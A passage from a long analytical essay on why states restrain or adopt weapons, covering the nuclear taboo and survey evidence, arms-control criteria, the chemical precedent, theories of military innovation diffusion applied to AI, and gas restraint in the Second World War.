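Nobody doubts that nuclear weapons work, so their absence from war since Nagasaki is much better evidence that restraint can hold. Fear of reprisal explains part of it. From about the late 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's cities. But the United States also fought wars against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999) examined how American leaders decided against using nuclear weapons in these wars, and argued that fear of retaliation cannot explain their decisions.

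In Korea the United States and its allies faced possible defeat after China entered the war in November 1950. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb the year before but could hardly have reached American cities with one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave military reasons against using atomic bombs: the stock was small and Europe might need it, Korea offered few good targets, and a bomb that failed to decide the battle would frighten enemies less afterwards. Other officers saw plenty of targets, and Tannenwald points out that whether officers found targets tended to depend on whether they wanted to use the bomb.

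Sometimes there was a clear target. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, had the largest ordinary bomb in the arsenal dropped on a dam on the Yalu River, and it left only a small scar. He reported that destroying the dam would take an atomic bomb, but President Truman refused to use one. Truman had already seen how allies reacted to the idea. When he let slip at a press conference in late November that atomic weapons were under consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. State Department officials also warned that Asians would see a second atomic attack on Asians as racist.

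Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, had no such objection. He thought atomic weapons were cheaper than ordinary ones and told his advisers that the "tabu" on them would have to be destroyed. By then the United States had more than a thousand of them. In May his National Security Council approved a plan for a major attack on China if the peace talks failed. In one version, American forces would use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts and then hit them with atomic weapons. A few weeks later China accepted terms. Tannenwald grants that this luck explains a good deal of the restraint in 1953, but says the taboo helped by buying time.

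The next crises are harder to interpret. In the spring of 1954 Vietnamese forces surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, and Pentagon planners thought that three small atomic bombs could break the siege. The French foreign minister, Georges Bidault, later claimed that the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had offered him two. Dulles denied it. Eisenhower wouldn't send even ordinary bombers without support from Congress and Britain, and he didn't get it, so the case shows reluctance to enter the war at all.

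In 1954–55 and 1958, China shelled islands in the Taiwan Strait held by the Chinese Nationalists. During the first crisis, Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons on military targets, much as one would use a bullet. In 1958, the Joint Chiefs expected to need nuclear strikes on Chinese airfields if China invaded. Eisenhower told them to plan to use conventional weapons first, and China did not invade.

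The United States accepted defeat in a long war in Vietnam without using its nuclear weapons. Small nuclear bombs could have wrecked ports, bridges and railways. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser until 1966, later said that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had played very little part in the decision. Officials did fear that China would enter the war and that they would then have to use nuclear weapons to stop it. But Tannenwald also finds that many of them disliked even studying the use of nuclear weapons. Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, described to State Department planners a device that would set off a nuclear explosion high over the battlefield but strike the target only with conventional effects. The planners unanimously opposed it. In 1968 General William Westmoreland set up a secret group to study using nuclear weapons to defend the besieged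 base at Khe Sanh, but Washington shut it down for fear of a leak.

Nixon had fewer qualms about nuclear weapons. In 1969 his aides planned a huge attack on North Vietnam called Duck Hook, and a separate secret study examined using nuclear weapons against the railways to China. He cancelled Duck Hook after mass protests that October. Tannenwald sees little reason to think Nixon would have held back if he could have used nuclear weapons in secret.

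By the 1991 war with Iraq, President George H. W. Bush had privately decided not to reply with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones, though his government hinted in public that it might.

#### How the taboo is supposed to work

According to Tannenwald, the taboo can restrain even leaders who see nothing wrong with nuclear weapons, such as Eisenhower and Nixon, because they may still fear the reaction of allies and voters. Other leaders believe that using them would be wrong, or that a civilised country doesn't do such things. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of the 1960s, privately advised two presidents never to use them first, although official policy in Europe depended on the threat to do so. The taboo also leads people to treat all nuclear weapons as a separate class, so that using a small one on troops in a desert is as forbidden as using a large one on a city.

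American leaders did not expect this in the 1950s. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, predicted in 1956 that the world would come to accept the use of nuclear weapons. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) traces the taboo largely to protest movements, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons, which campaigned against the wishes of the United States. If this is right, powerful states do not always decide which weapons become normal.

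A skeptic of the taboo can answer that the United States won easily in 1991 and did not need nuclear weapons. Tannenwald replies that it had good alternatives partly because it had spent decades building forces that could fight without nuclear weapons. This is partly convincing, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any military reason for restraint can then count as an effect of the taboo. The survival of the United States was also not at stake in any of these wars. They show that a great power may accept a stalemate or a defeat abroad without using its most destructive weapon, but not whether it would accept the loss of its own territory or government.

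### Surveys that test the taboo

Tannenwald defines the taboo as a belief, so researchers can look for it with surveys. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda had a laboratory in Syria for making a nuclear bomb, and that the United States could destroy it with either conventional or nuclear missiles. They gave different groups different odds that each strike would succeed. Only about a fifth of people preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, but support rose as the conventional missiles became less likely to work. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, 77% said they would approve of it after it had been carried out.

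In that version, the two strikes killed similar numbers of civilians. Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms* describes another version, in which the nuclear strike was again twice as likely to work. But it would kill about 25,000 Syrian civilians, compared with 100 for the ordinary strike. Even so, 39% preferred the nuclear strike and 52% said they would approve of it. The three researchers concluded that Americans have only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judge them mainly by whether they work.

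Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino then adapted the choice Truman faced in 1945. In a survey in July 2015, people read about an American war with Iran in which the president could either continue a ground attack and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Sagan told a Harvard audience that about 60% approved of a bomb that would kill 100,000 civilians (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). Approval hardly changed when the figure was two million. Stanford FSI's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* quotes their conclusion that public opinion is unlikely to seriously constrain a president in wartime.

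Foreign opinion might still restrain a president. According to NSC-68, a secret American policy paper of 1950 quoted by Schwartz (2024), foreigners would object to nuclear war more than Americans would. Schwartz tested this idea in *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth* with survey experiments in the United States and India that varied which country used the bomb. People supported a nuclear attack by an ally or partner as readily as one by their own government, with support ranging from 37% to 54%. They judged countries that were neither allies nor partners more harshly.

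These surveys are strong evidence against an absolute taboo, in which nobody would even consider using the weapons, but weaker evidence against a norm that sometimes restrains people. The questions spelled out the benefits of a nuclear strike, and in Schwartz's scenarios the target had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. As Schwartz acknowledges, support falls when people read vivid accounts of what the bomb does, and many respondents opposed nuclear use even in scenarios designed to make it attractive. Stanford CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* describes later work by Sagan and Valentino, which found that attitudes shift with the arguments people encounter in the press. A government at war would supply many of those arguments.

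The decision to launch nuclear weapons also belongs to leaders, not the public. Nixon held back because he expected a public outcry, and he would have done so whether or not a survey had supported that expectation. This kind of restraint can rest on a mistake about public opinion, but it may then weaken if leaders discover the mistake.

A survey of people with military training, who are closer to those who would carry out the order, gave more encouraging results. In June 2025, while Israel and then the United States were bombing Iranian nuclear sites, researchers asked 750 American veterans and serving troops about nuclear weapons. According to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority*, 44% said they would obey an order to take part in the nuclear bombing of a city and 42% said they would refuse. About a third thought the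 president should keep sole authority to launch, and that share fell by ten points during the crisis. Charli Carpenter, who directs the laboratory behind the survey, suggests that the nuclear taboo may be getting stronger. But a hypothetical order is easier to refuse than a real one, which troops are trained to obey.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports further experiments since 2019 with versions of the Iran scenario. It finds no general human attitude to nuclear weapons in war, and much depends on the situation and the person. This makes their use harder to forecast, since one person makes the decision in the United States, and perhaps in Russia.

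Leaders have recently been more willing to threaten nuclear use. Donald Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" in 2017, and Vladimir Putin has repeatedly made nuclear threats during Russia's war in Ukraine. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia has suffered enormous losses, yet Putin has not used a nuclear weapon. Believers in the taboo can take this as further evidence for it, but it is also consistent with Putin fearing the American response, or thinking that a nuclear weapon would gain him little on a thinly held front.

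### Agreed limits

Fear and taboos can restrain an army without a written agreement. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught with it. Treaties can help by setting out exactly what each side expects of the other. In their CNAS review of past attempts at arms control, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth argue that limits on weapons succeed when they are both desirable and feasible.

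Desirability is a balance between a weapon's military value and its perceived horror, which can come from the wounds it causes, the civilians it kills or the way it upsets the political order. Feasibility depends on four things:

- clarity, so that both sides know what they have given up;
- the ability to comply, which is where the prize rules failed with submarines;
- verification, meaning some way to see whether the other side is complying, with or without inspectors;
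- the number of states that must agree.

Scharre and Lamberth find that total bans usually outlast rules about when and where an army may use a weapon. A rule such as "no gas" is easy to understand, and any use of gas breaks it. Complicated rules have worked better in peacetime, as with the Cold War treaties that limited missile numbers, which needed only two parties. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter little, and habit matters more. Ancient revulsion at poison probably helped the modern bans on gas and germs. One odd result is that police may use tear gas on rioters, but soldiers may not use it on the enemy.

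#### Blinding lasers and bombs from balloons

By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could blind soldiers, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. The Red Cross and human rights groups campaigned against these weapons. In October 1995 a UN conference adopted a protocol banning laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. China, Russia and the United States all later joined, and no army is known to have used such a weapon in battle since.

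The model explains this fairly well. Armies gave up little under the ban, because they could still dazzle an enemy temporarily with a weaker laser and could keep the lasers that measure range and guide bombs. The horror of being blinded was strong, though Scharre and Lamberth admit it isn't obvious why it is worse than being killed. The protocol has no inspectors, but it defines the banned weapon by its purpose, which was wise because nobody in 1995 could predict how lasers would develop.

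An older ban did not hold. In 1899 the first Hague conference prohibited dropping explosives from balloons for five years. Balloons at the time drifted with the wind and could hit very little, and the American delegate asked for a time limit in case they improved, which they did. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, Britain and the United States accepted it, but Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not. Italy dropped small bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911, and German airships were bombing Belgian and British towns within months of the outbreak of war in 1914.

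| | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Bombs from balloons, 1899 |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low, because armies could keep other lasers | Low in 1899, but rising fast by 1907 |
| Perceived horror | High | Moderate, mostly concern for towns |
| Clarity | Good: a ban on a purpose | Good, but only for five years |
| Ability to comply | Easy | Easy until armies had aircraft |
| Verification | No inspectors, but doctors might notice the injuries | Easy, since anyone can see a bomb fall |
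| States needed | All the likely makers joined | Five great powers declined to renew |

The ban on bombing from balloons was clear and easy to check, but it failed once armies saw what aircraft could do. This supports the review's finding that military value matters most. The laser ban has not yet had its hardest test, a major war between great powers, because there has been none since 1995. In a footnote, Scharre and Lamberth suggest that the ban might end if armies used lasers for other purposes and blinded people by accident, because they would soon start doing it on purpose.

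#### Two other lists of criteria

Scharre and Lamberth built on work by two legal scholars. Sean Watts lists six features that make a weapon easier or harder to regulate: its effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether military doctors can treat its wounds, how far it disrupts the social or military order, and how notorious it is. Rebecca Crootof lists eight factors that affect whether a ban works. She argues that a ban is more likely to work if the weapon causes needless suffering, can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, has proved to be of little military use, and isn't the only way to achieve some end. It also helps if the ban is narrow and clear, builds on an earlier treaty, and has the support of the public and of enough states, including those that make the weapon.

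Watts and Crootof both put effectiveness first. Watts looks mostly at the weapon, whereas Crootof also looks at how governments write the ban and who joins it, which diplomats can change. They differ somewhat on weapons that upset the balance of power. Watts notes that powerful states often try to control these, as medieval rulers did with the crossbow, but thinks they rarely succeed. Neither list gives much space to whether each side can see what the other is doing, a factor that Scharre and Lamberth add. This matters most in wartime, when an army that suspects cheating has little reason to wait for proof.

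All three schemes are better at explaining the past than at forecasting. States have banned gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are more horrible, and Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the greater value of nuclear weapons. A forecaster has to judge a weapon's value before armies decide whether to give it up, as the delegates of 1899 did with balloons, and that is harder than judging it afterwards. Lena Trabucco, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, argues from the same history that bans on weapons central to military power usually collapse. Trabucco also notes that many colonial powers read the 1899 ban on expanding bullets as applying only to wars between European nations. Japan's germ attacks and the colonial use of these bullets suggest that restraint protects strong enemies best, and so would be more likely to hold in a war between great powers.

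### The chemical precedent

Countries can refrain from using a particular weapon even in a large and destructive war. Alexei Fenenko, who teaches world politics at Moscow State University, argues in *“Long Peace” and Nuclear Weapons* (2019) that Russia and the United States could fight a large war without using nuclear weapons, just as the main European powers fought the Second World War without using gas on one another. He calls this the "chemical precedent". Before 1939 many people expected a chemical war, and governments built shelters and drilled civilians in gas masks. The threat of gas didn't stop Germany from attacking, and France surrendered in 1940 and Germany in 1945 without using their chemical weapons.

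Fenenko concludes from this that the threat of terrible damage may not prevent a war, that fighting between nuclear powers need not turn nuclear, and that a state facing complete defeat may still not use its worst weapons. The Soviet Union and Japan both had poison gas but fought at Nomonhan without a chemical exchange. He thinks nuclear weapons now serve mainly to guarantee that an enemy won't use its own.

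The comparison works only if gas was nearly as frightening then as nuclear weapons are now, and Fenenko overstates how deadly gas was. He says that it killed 1.5 million people in the First World War, about sixteen times Prentiss's estimate. Masks protected most soldiers from gas, but nothing comparable protects a city from a nuclear missile. A leader who is losing might therefore expect far more from a nuclear weapon than Hitler could from gas, whatever Hitler's reasons for not using it. Fenenko answers that armies have experience of using gas in battle but almost none of using nuclear weapons, so nobody knows how much nuclear weapons would achieve. That is true, and the uncertainty deters cautious leaders, but it could just as easily tempt a desperate one to use them.

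The nuclear precedent is more convincing as evidence of what happens to the use of other weapons. Tannenwald notes that in the 1991 Gulf War, American forces used fuel-air explosives, whose blast officials compared to that of a small nuclear weapon, and destroyed power and water systems on which civilians depended. She thinks the nuclear taboo helped make such attacks look acceptable because they were not nuclear. Two great powers that trusted each other not to use nuclear weapons could fight a very long war, and each would have strong reason to use its other weapons as fully as it could.

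## The view that adoption is slow and depends on organisations and industry

People who think adoption is slow believe that the ability of armed forces to absorb a technology explains more about its use than the decision to use or withhold it. Even a great power with every reason to use a weapon fully may lack people who can operate and repair it, officers willing to reorganise around it, or factories that can replace what the enemy destroys. The Soviet Union tried for decades to build up carrier warfare and failed, although no treaty or taboo barred it from doing so. People who hold this view therefore study which armed forces can absorb a technology and how many years it takes them.

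### Adoption-capacity theory

The best-known version of this view is the adoption-capacity theory in Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Horowitz argues that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires, and on whether a state can manage both.

Horowitz calls the money needed to adopt a technology its financial intensity. This is mostly the price of each ship, aircraft or bomb, and it tends to be lower when civilians buy the same technology. Organisational capital is a force's ability to change its doctrine, education and training. According to Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz estimates it from three signs. A force has more of it if it defines its job broadly, as the US Marines do compared with the US Army, if it spends more on experiments, and if it is young. He counts a force's age from the state's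 last regime change or defeat in a major war, on the theory that such shocks break old habits.

Innovations that require more money or reorganisation spread more slowly, and fewer states attempt them. The first state to adopt one gains power for as long as no other state has it. Later adopters find it easier because they can copy earlier ones. Lin-Greenberg's 2024 MIT teaching slides, *Emerging Technology + International Security*, lay out the predictions for each combination of money and reorganisation required.

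| Money needed | Reorganisation needed | Spread | Expected effect on the balance of power | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Fast | Small and brief | Chemical warfare |
| High | Low | Medium | Favours existing powers; shorter lead for the first adopter | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Medium | Threatens existing powers; longer lead | The German attacks of 1940; suicide bombing |
| High | High | Slow | Large and lasting; longer lead | Carrier warfare |

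Poison gas in the First World War only partly fits this view. Britain copied Germany's use of chlorine within months, but took more than a year to copy mustard gas, which German dye factories could make almost at once. Even a weapon that is cheap and easy to use can depend on an industry that one side lacks.

### Aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons

A navy needs a lot of money and reorganisation to adopt aircraft carriers. The crew has to launch and recover aircraft from a moving deck, and the ship has to work closely with the rest of the fleet. Admirals who had made their careers in battleships also had to accept that aircraft would make most of the attacks. Japan and the United States each commissioned their first carrier in 1922, so both navies had nearly twenty years of practice before they fought each other.

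Few other navies have adopted aircraft carriers. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz judged in 2018 that China was only starting to become competent with them after two decades of work. China has continued, and commissioned its third carrier in November 2025. Most navies never tried. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of Horowitz's 2010 book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, quotes his finding that they much preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. Others relied on an alliance with the United States.

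Nuclear weapons cost enormous sums but required less reorganisation than aircraft carriers. The American air force dropped the first two from a type of bomber that it was already flying over Japan. Even a crude bomb makes a state formidable, while a badly run carrier is of little use and vulnerable to attack. Under the theory, the main barrier is therefore cost, which should fall as more scientists learn how to build the weapons. A state can also spread the cost over many years. An article in War on the Rocks argues that determined states usually get the conventional weapons they want, or something close, and that nuclear weapons are easier to get than people expect.

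Being late can also be an advantage. The British battleship *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, made older battleships obsolete, and Britain had more of those than any other country. Germany had fewer to replace and, after a bad start, gained on the British fleet.

### Criticism of the theory

A reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies argues that Horowitz's theory neglects how badly a state wants a weapon. North Korea built nuclear weapons although it is one of the world's poorest countries, while South Korea, which is far richer, gave up its nuclear programme once it had American protection. Horowitz answers that desire may explain which states try but not which succeed. The reviewer also finds organisational capital so loosely defined that the argument risks being circular, with a navy's adoption of carriers serving as the evidence that it had the capacity to adopt them.

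The most detailed dispute is about terrorist groups, which interest students of military innovation partly because they far outnumber great powers. Horowitz analysed 233 groups, 41 of which adopted suicide bombing, and found that older groups were less likely to adopt it. He reasoned that age had made them rigid. In his account, the long-established Provisional IRA did not adopt the tactic, while the much younger al-Qaeda did.

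In *The spread of military innovations* (2014), Gilli and Gilli concluded that suicide bombing does not support Horowitz's theory. Horowitz had measured each group's age from its founding to 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and collapsed within a year counted as 23 years old. Eighteen of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when every terrorist knew about the tactic and some groups may have formed in order to use it. Gilli and Gilli thought that size was a better measure of rigidity than age, and that groups facing armies with many armoured vehicles had more reason to use suicide bombers. Once they allowed for this incentive, age was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models.

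Horowitz replied that Gilli and Gilli had misunderstood the theory, which drew on a wide range of management research, not just work on large firms. He wrote that the important factor was whether a group had formed before or after 1981, around when suicide bombing began. He also objected that a count of armoured vehicles is a poor guide to attacks on police stations and buses, and that their figures stopped in 2001. In *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015), Gilli and Gilli admitted that the measure was imperfect but answered that a founding date does not distinguish groups that could not adopt the tactic from groups that did not want to.

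Their argument is the stronger one, though it damages one test of the theory more than the whole theory. They agree that organisational obstacles slow the spread of military innovations in general, and have found such obstacles in drone warfare. But the problem they identified, that failure to adopt a technology may reflect a lack of need rather than a lack of ability, also applies to states. A navy without carriers may lack the skill to run them, or may have no distant coast to attack. Similarly, an army that makes little use of AI in peacetime may be incapable of using it, or may see no need yet. A year into a major war, only the incapable army would still be without it.

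### General-purpose technologies

Horowitz's theory works best for an innovation with one main purpose, such as the aircraft carrier. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Allan Dafoe of the AI company DeepMind argue in *Engines of power* (2023) that technologies with many purposes affect armed forces differently.

This view draws on the economics of general-purpose technologies. When factory owners first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, they usually kept the shafts and belts that carried power from one engine to every machine, and gained little. Productivity rose when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. In the United States this happened mostly in the 1920s, four decades after the main inventions.

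Ding and Dafoe expect something similar in armed forces. No single use of the technology will matter much, but improvements in communications, transport, supply and weapons will add up. The largest effects will come late, because each use needs its own training and other inventions to go with it. Some effects will be indirect, since a more productive economy can make more and better weapons.

Their main prediction is that armed forces that can draw on a large civilian industry will gain an advantage over those that can't. Civilians have far more uses for a general-purpose technology than soldiers do, so civilian firms employ most of the experts and set the technical standards. They say that buying one dynamo doesn't count as adopting electricity, and they exclude aircraft engines and nuclear power from the theory because these have fewer uses and their military and civilian versions have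 developed separately.

### Electricity in war

The French used searchlights during the Prussian siege of Paris in 1870–71, and other armies and navies soon bought them to guard forts and harbours at night. The British navy began firing guns electrically in the early 1870s. By 1914 electrical range finders and communications let an officer high in a battleship aim all its heavy guns together, which made long-range fire much more effective. The Russians jammed Japanese ships' radio signals in 1904, and in the First World War the British tracked German submarines by their radio transmissions. British codebreakers also read a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance, which helped bring the United States into the war in 1917.

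Hardly anyone had expected this. Writers of the time imagined electric rays that would blow up ammunition magazines from miles away, and the inventor of the Gatling gun thought that a powerful electrical weapon would bring world peace. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), an earlier and more detailed draft, describes the mistakes of Bradley Fiske, an officer and inventor who did as much as anyone to electrify the US Navy. In 1904 he wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". The idea of a death ray survived into the 1930s, when the British Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to look into one. He thought it unlikely to work and suggested using radio to detect aircraft instead, which led to British radar.

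Ding and Dafoe date the main steps for a few uses of electricity.

| Use | Introduced | First used in war | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | 1900, British fleet | Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | 1914, Britain |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | First World War, with poor results | 1938, Germany |
| Electric firing of naval guns | Early 1870s, Britain | First World War | 1914, half the British battle fleet |
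| Electrically driven machine guns | 1950s, United States | Vietnam War, 1960s | Vietnam War, with 10,000 bought |

The delays vary widely. Naval radio took fourteen years to go from introduction to wide use, and the electric firing of naval guns took about forty. The dates are also open to argument. Ding and Dafoe trace electric firing to a motor from 1886, but the British navy was firing guns electrically before then. It is debatable whether machine guns on helicopters should be treated as part of the same development as guns on battleships.

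Some of the delay came from the armed forces themselves. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because senior officers at sea did not want to take orders from the shore. Skilled people were also scarce. In the years before 1914, private firms paid electricians about $100 a month, while the US Army offered its electrician sergeants about $40. The army built its coastal forts with direct current while civilian power companies were moving to alternating current, and it eventually had to switch. The British army's corps of electrical and mechanical engineers, set up only in 1942, had 158,000 members by May 1945.

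The indirect effect through industry is harder to measure. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55% in 1919. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the First World War. In the Second World War, American factories built more than 250,000, more than Britain and Germany combined. Electricity made mass production much easier, but governments also spent vast sums on aircraft, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed to the increase. Economists have also disagreed about whether electrification raised productivity in every industrial country. Ding and Dafoe cite one study that doubts it and a later one, based on patents, that supports it.

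### Britain and Russia compared

Ding and Dafoe test their prediction about civilian industry by comparing Britain with Russia, a great power whose army was far behind in electrical equipment. In August 1914 the Germans destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg, in East Prussia, and captured about 100,000 men. One of the two Russian armies in the campaign had 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their radio messages reliably, so the Germans could read Russian marching orders.

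The Russian armed forces had tried hard to avoid this by paying for research, training scientists, subsidising Russian firms and testing new equipment. They were very good at electrically fired sea mines, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from their mine school. But Russia had no leading electrical company of its own and imported its transformers and measuring instruments. When the war cut off these imports, Russian factories could not make replacements. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930.

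Russia was poorer than Britain in most ways, so something broader than its electrical industry might explain its trouble with electricity. To test this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which appeared at about the same time but had few uses outside war. Russia nearly kept up with Britain in submarines. It launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912 and began the First World War with 18 modern submarines. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships during the war, and one class of Russian submarines sank eight in 1916 and 1917. Ding and Dafoe conclude that neither a general lack of money nor a culture hostile to new technology can explain why Russia did so much worse with electricity.

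The comparison is clever but doesn't quite prove this. A poor country can find good crews for 18 submarines much more easily than it can find tens of thousands of signallers and electricians. A shortage of schools would have made those specialists scarce even if Russia had had a good electrical company. The two technologies also overlap, since submarines ran on electric motors under water, and Russia's boats depended on German engines that the country could no longer buy.

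Germany would have been a harder test. It had a larger electrical industry than Britain before 1914, yet Britain did better at intercepting and reading naval signals, partly through luck. The Russians recovered a German codebook from a cruiser that had run aground in the Baltic and gave the British a copy. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case. Their case is good evidence that a technology with many uses takes decades to spread through armed forces and needs a great many technicians, but weaker evidence about which of two industrial powers, such as the United States and China, will gain more from it.

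### Will AI spread quickly between states?

In 2018 Horowitz thought military AI could spread quickly or slowly. It should spread quickly if the most important military uses are close to commercial ones, such as recognising objects in images. Companies in many countries would have reasons to copy each other's work, and researchers publish much of theirs. Training an advanced system takes a great deal of computing power, but running it takes much less. A remotely piloted drone and one that flies itself can look identical from outside, because the difference is software. If AI did spread quickly, the first country to adopt it would not stay ahead for long, and the gap between the United States, China and others could narrow. Horowitz compared this to the competition in steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century, which involved many countries.

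But some uses have no close civilian equivalent, such as software that coordinates a whole battle. Armies must also protect their systems against jamming, hacking and deception, which matter less in many civilian uses. If uses like these matter most, or if computing stays too expensive for most states, AI will spread slowly. The United States, China and Russia would then compete mainly with one another, and whichever of them reorganised first could gain a long lead.

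Ding and Dafoe disagree with the idea that commercial technology evens out military power between countries. Before 1914, Russia could buy dynamos and telephones from abroad, but its army still couldn't use electricity well. They expect AI to favour armed forces with access to many ordinary AI engineers over those with a few star researchers, because many engineers can adapt general systems to hundreds of particular jobs. They think the largest effects will be in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support, and that autonomous weapons will matter less. If today's strongest military powers also have the strongest links to civilian AI, the technology will reinforce their position.

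Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s, and if it follows electricity's timetable, its full military effect might not come until around the 2050s. This estimate deserves little weight because it relies on one earlier technology, whose own dates are uncertain, and because Ding and Dafoe themselves cite evidence that new general-purpose technologies now raise productivity sooner than they used to. AI has also improved very quickly since they wrote. They would answer that a technology can progress rapidly without being adopted rapidly, and the US Navy's fifteen-year experience with radio supports this. But AI, unlike the electric motor, can help with its own adoption by writing the software that connects it to other systems and helping to train the people who use it. This could shorten the delay considerably, though it would not make senior officers more willing to give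 up authority.

Even if AI takes decades to have its full effect, some uses will arrive much sooner. Armies used the telegraph and searchlights in war long before electricity had its full effect. A major war in the next few years could therefore involve a lot of AI and still come before AI matters most.

Horowitz and Ding and Dafoe all expect many countries to have military AI, so the better evidence for settling their disagreement is how well different armed forces use similar systems. If a middle-sized state with few AI firms bought or copied commercial models and, within two or three years, used them across its forces about as well as the United States or China, that would favour Horowitz's fast-spreading case. If dozens of states had the same models but only those with large AI industries could fit them to most of their units, keep them running and update them when the enemy changed tactics,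 Ding and Dafoe would look right. A lasting lead would support Ding and Dafoe only if it persisted in uses that draw on AI anyone can buy, because Horowitz also expects a lasting lead where the technology comes from secret military research.

A war between the United States and China would be a limited test of this theory, because both have very large AI industries. Ding and Dafoe suggested in 2023 that China's armed forces had weak links to its civilian technology firms, but their source was a book from 2013. The theory is more useful for understanding each side's allies, many of which rely on foreign chips and models. This dependence may be barely noticeable in peacetime, as it was in Russia before 1914, but a war that cut off the supply would soon show how much of their military AI they could maintain themselves.

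## Why was gas held back in the Second World War when submarines and bombers were not?

Between the wars, governments condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas as especially inhumane. When Britain and Germany went to war in September 1939, both wanted to keep limits on all three. By October German submarines were attacking British merchant ships almost freely. The limits on bombing cities broke down during the summer of 1940. But neither country used gas on the other, even when Germany faced complete defeat in 1945.

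Comparing gas with submarines and bombers is the best historical test of what produces restraint, because the same enemies were fighting the same war. As Legro pointed out in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), differences in what was at stake can't explain why gas was held back and the other two were not.

### The rules and how long they lasted

A 1930 treaty restated the old prize rules for submarines, and the major powers, including Germany, reaffirmed them in the London Protocol of 1936. Hitler ordered his captains to obey because he hoped to avoid war with Britain or, as had happened in 1917, with the United States. But a German submarine sank a British liner on the day Britain declared war. Britain took defensive measures, some of which went against the spirit of the protocol, and German submariners cited these measures when they asked to be freed from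 the rules. British submarines kept to the rules until the spring of 1940. The American navy ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

There was no treaty on bombing, though governments tried hard to write one. Britain even considered giving up its naval blockade, its most effective weapon at sea, in exchange for limits on air attack. When war came, Britain and Germany agreed not to bomb civilians or undefended cities, and for about nine months they mostly kept to this in attacks on each other. But German bombers devastated Warsaw in September 1939 and Rotterdam in May 1940, and historians still argue over whether these cities were defended, which would have made them lawful targets. On 15 May 1940, the day after Rotterdam, the British cabinet approved a bombing offensive against Germany. The German air force began its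 long assault on London on 7 September. In 1942 Britain formally made German civilian morale the main target of its bombing.

Governments had banned gas shells in 1899 and then fired millions of them in the First World War. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon and banning only its use on cities. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, instead pushed through a ban on any first use. The Washington treaty never came into force, but diplomats based the Geneva Protocol of 1925 on its gas clause. Most states joined the protocol on condition that they could retaliate with gas, so in practice it was a promise not to use gas first. Britain and Germany repeated that promise to each other at the start of the war. The United States had signed the protocol but not ratified it.

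In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald trace the ban on gas partly to luck. Delegates accepted it because they thought it repeated older promises and was unlikely to change much. In Britain and the United States, the chemical industry and the armies' chemical departments had wildly exaggerated the dangers of gas, though soldiers could protect themselves against it better than against any other new weapon of the time. The industry wanted tariffs, and the departments wanted to save their budgets. Opponents of gas repeated these exaggerations, and the public demanded a ban.

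### Fear of reprisal

The usual explanation is that each side held back its gas for fear that the other would reply with gas. Leaders certainly had this fear. Britain issued gas masks to its whole population, and in 1942 Winston Churchill promised Stalin that if Germany used gas on Soviet troops, the Allies would use it on Germany. His chiefs of staff were alarmed, partly because Britain had no way to check a Soviet report of a gas attack.

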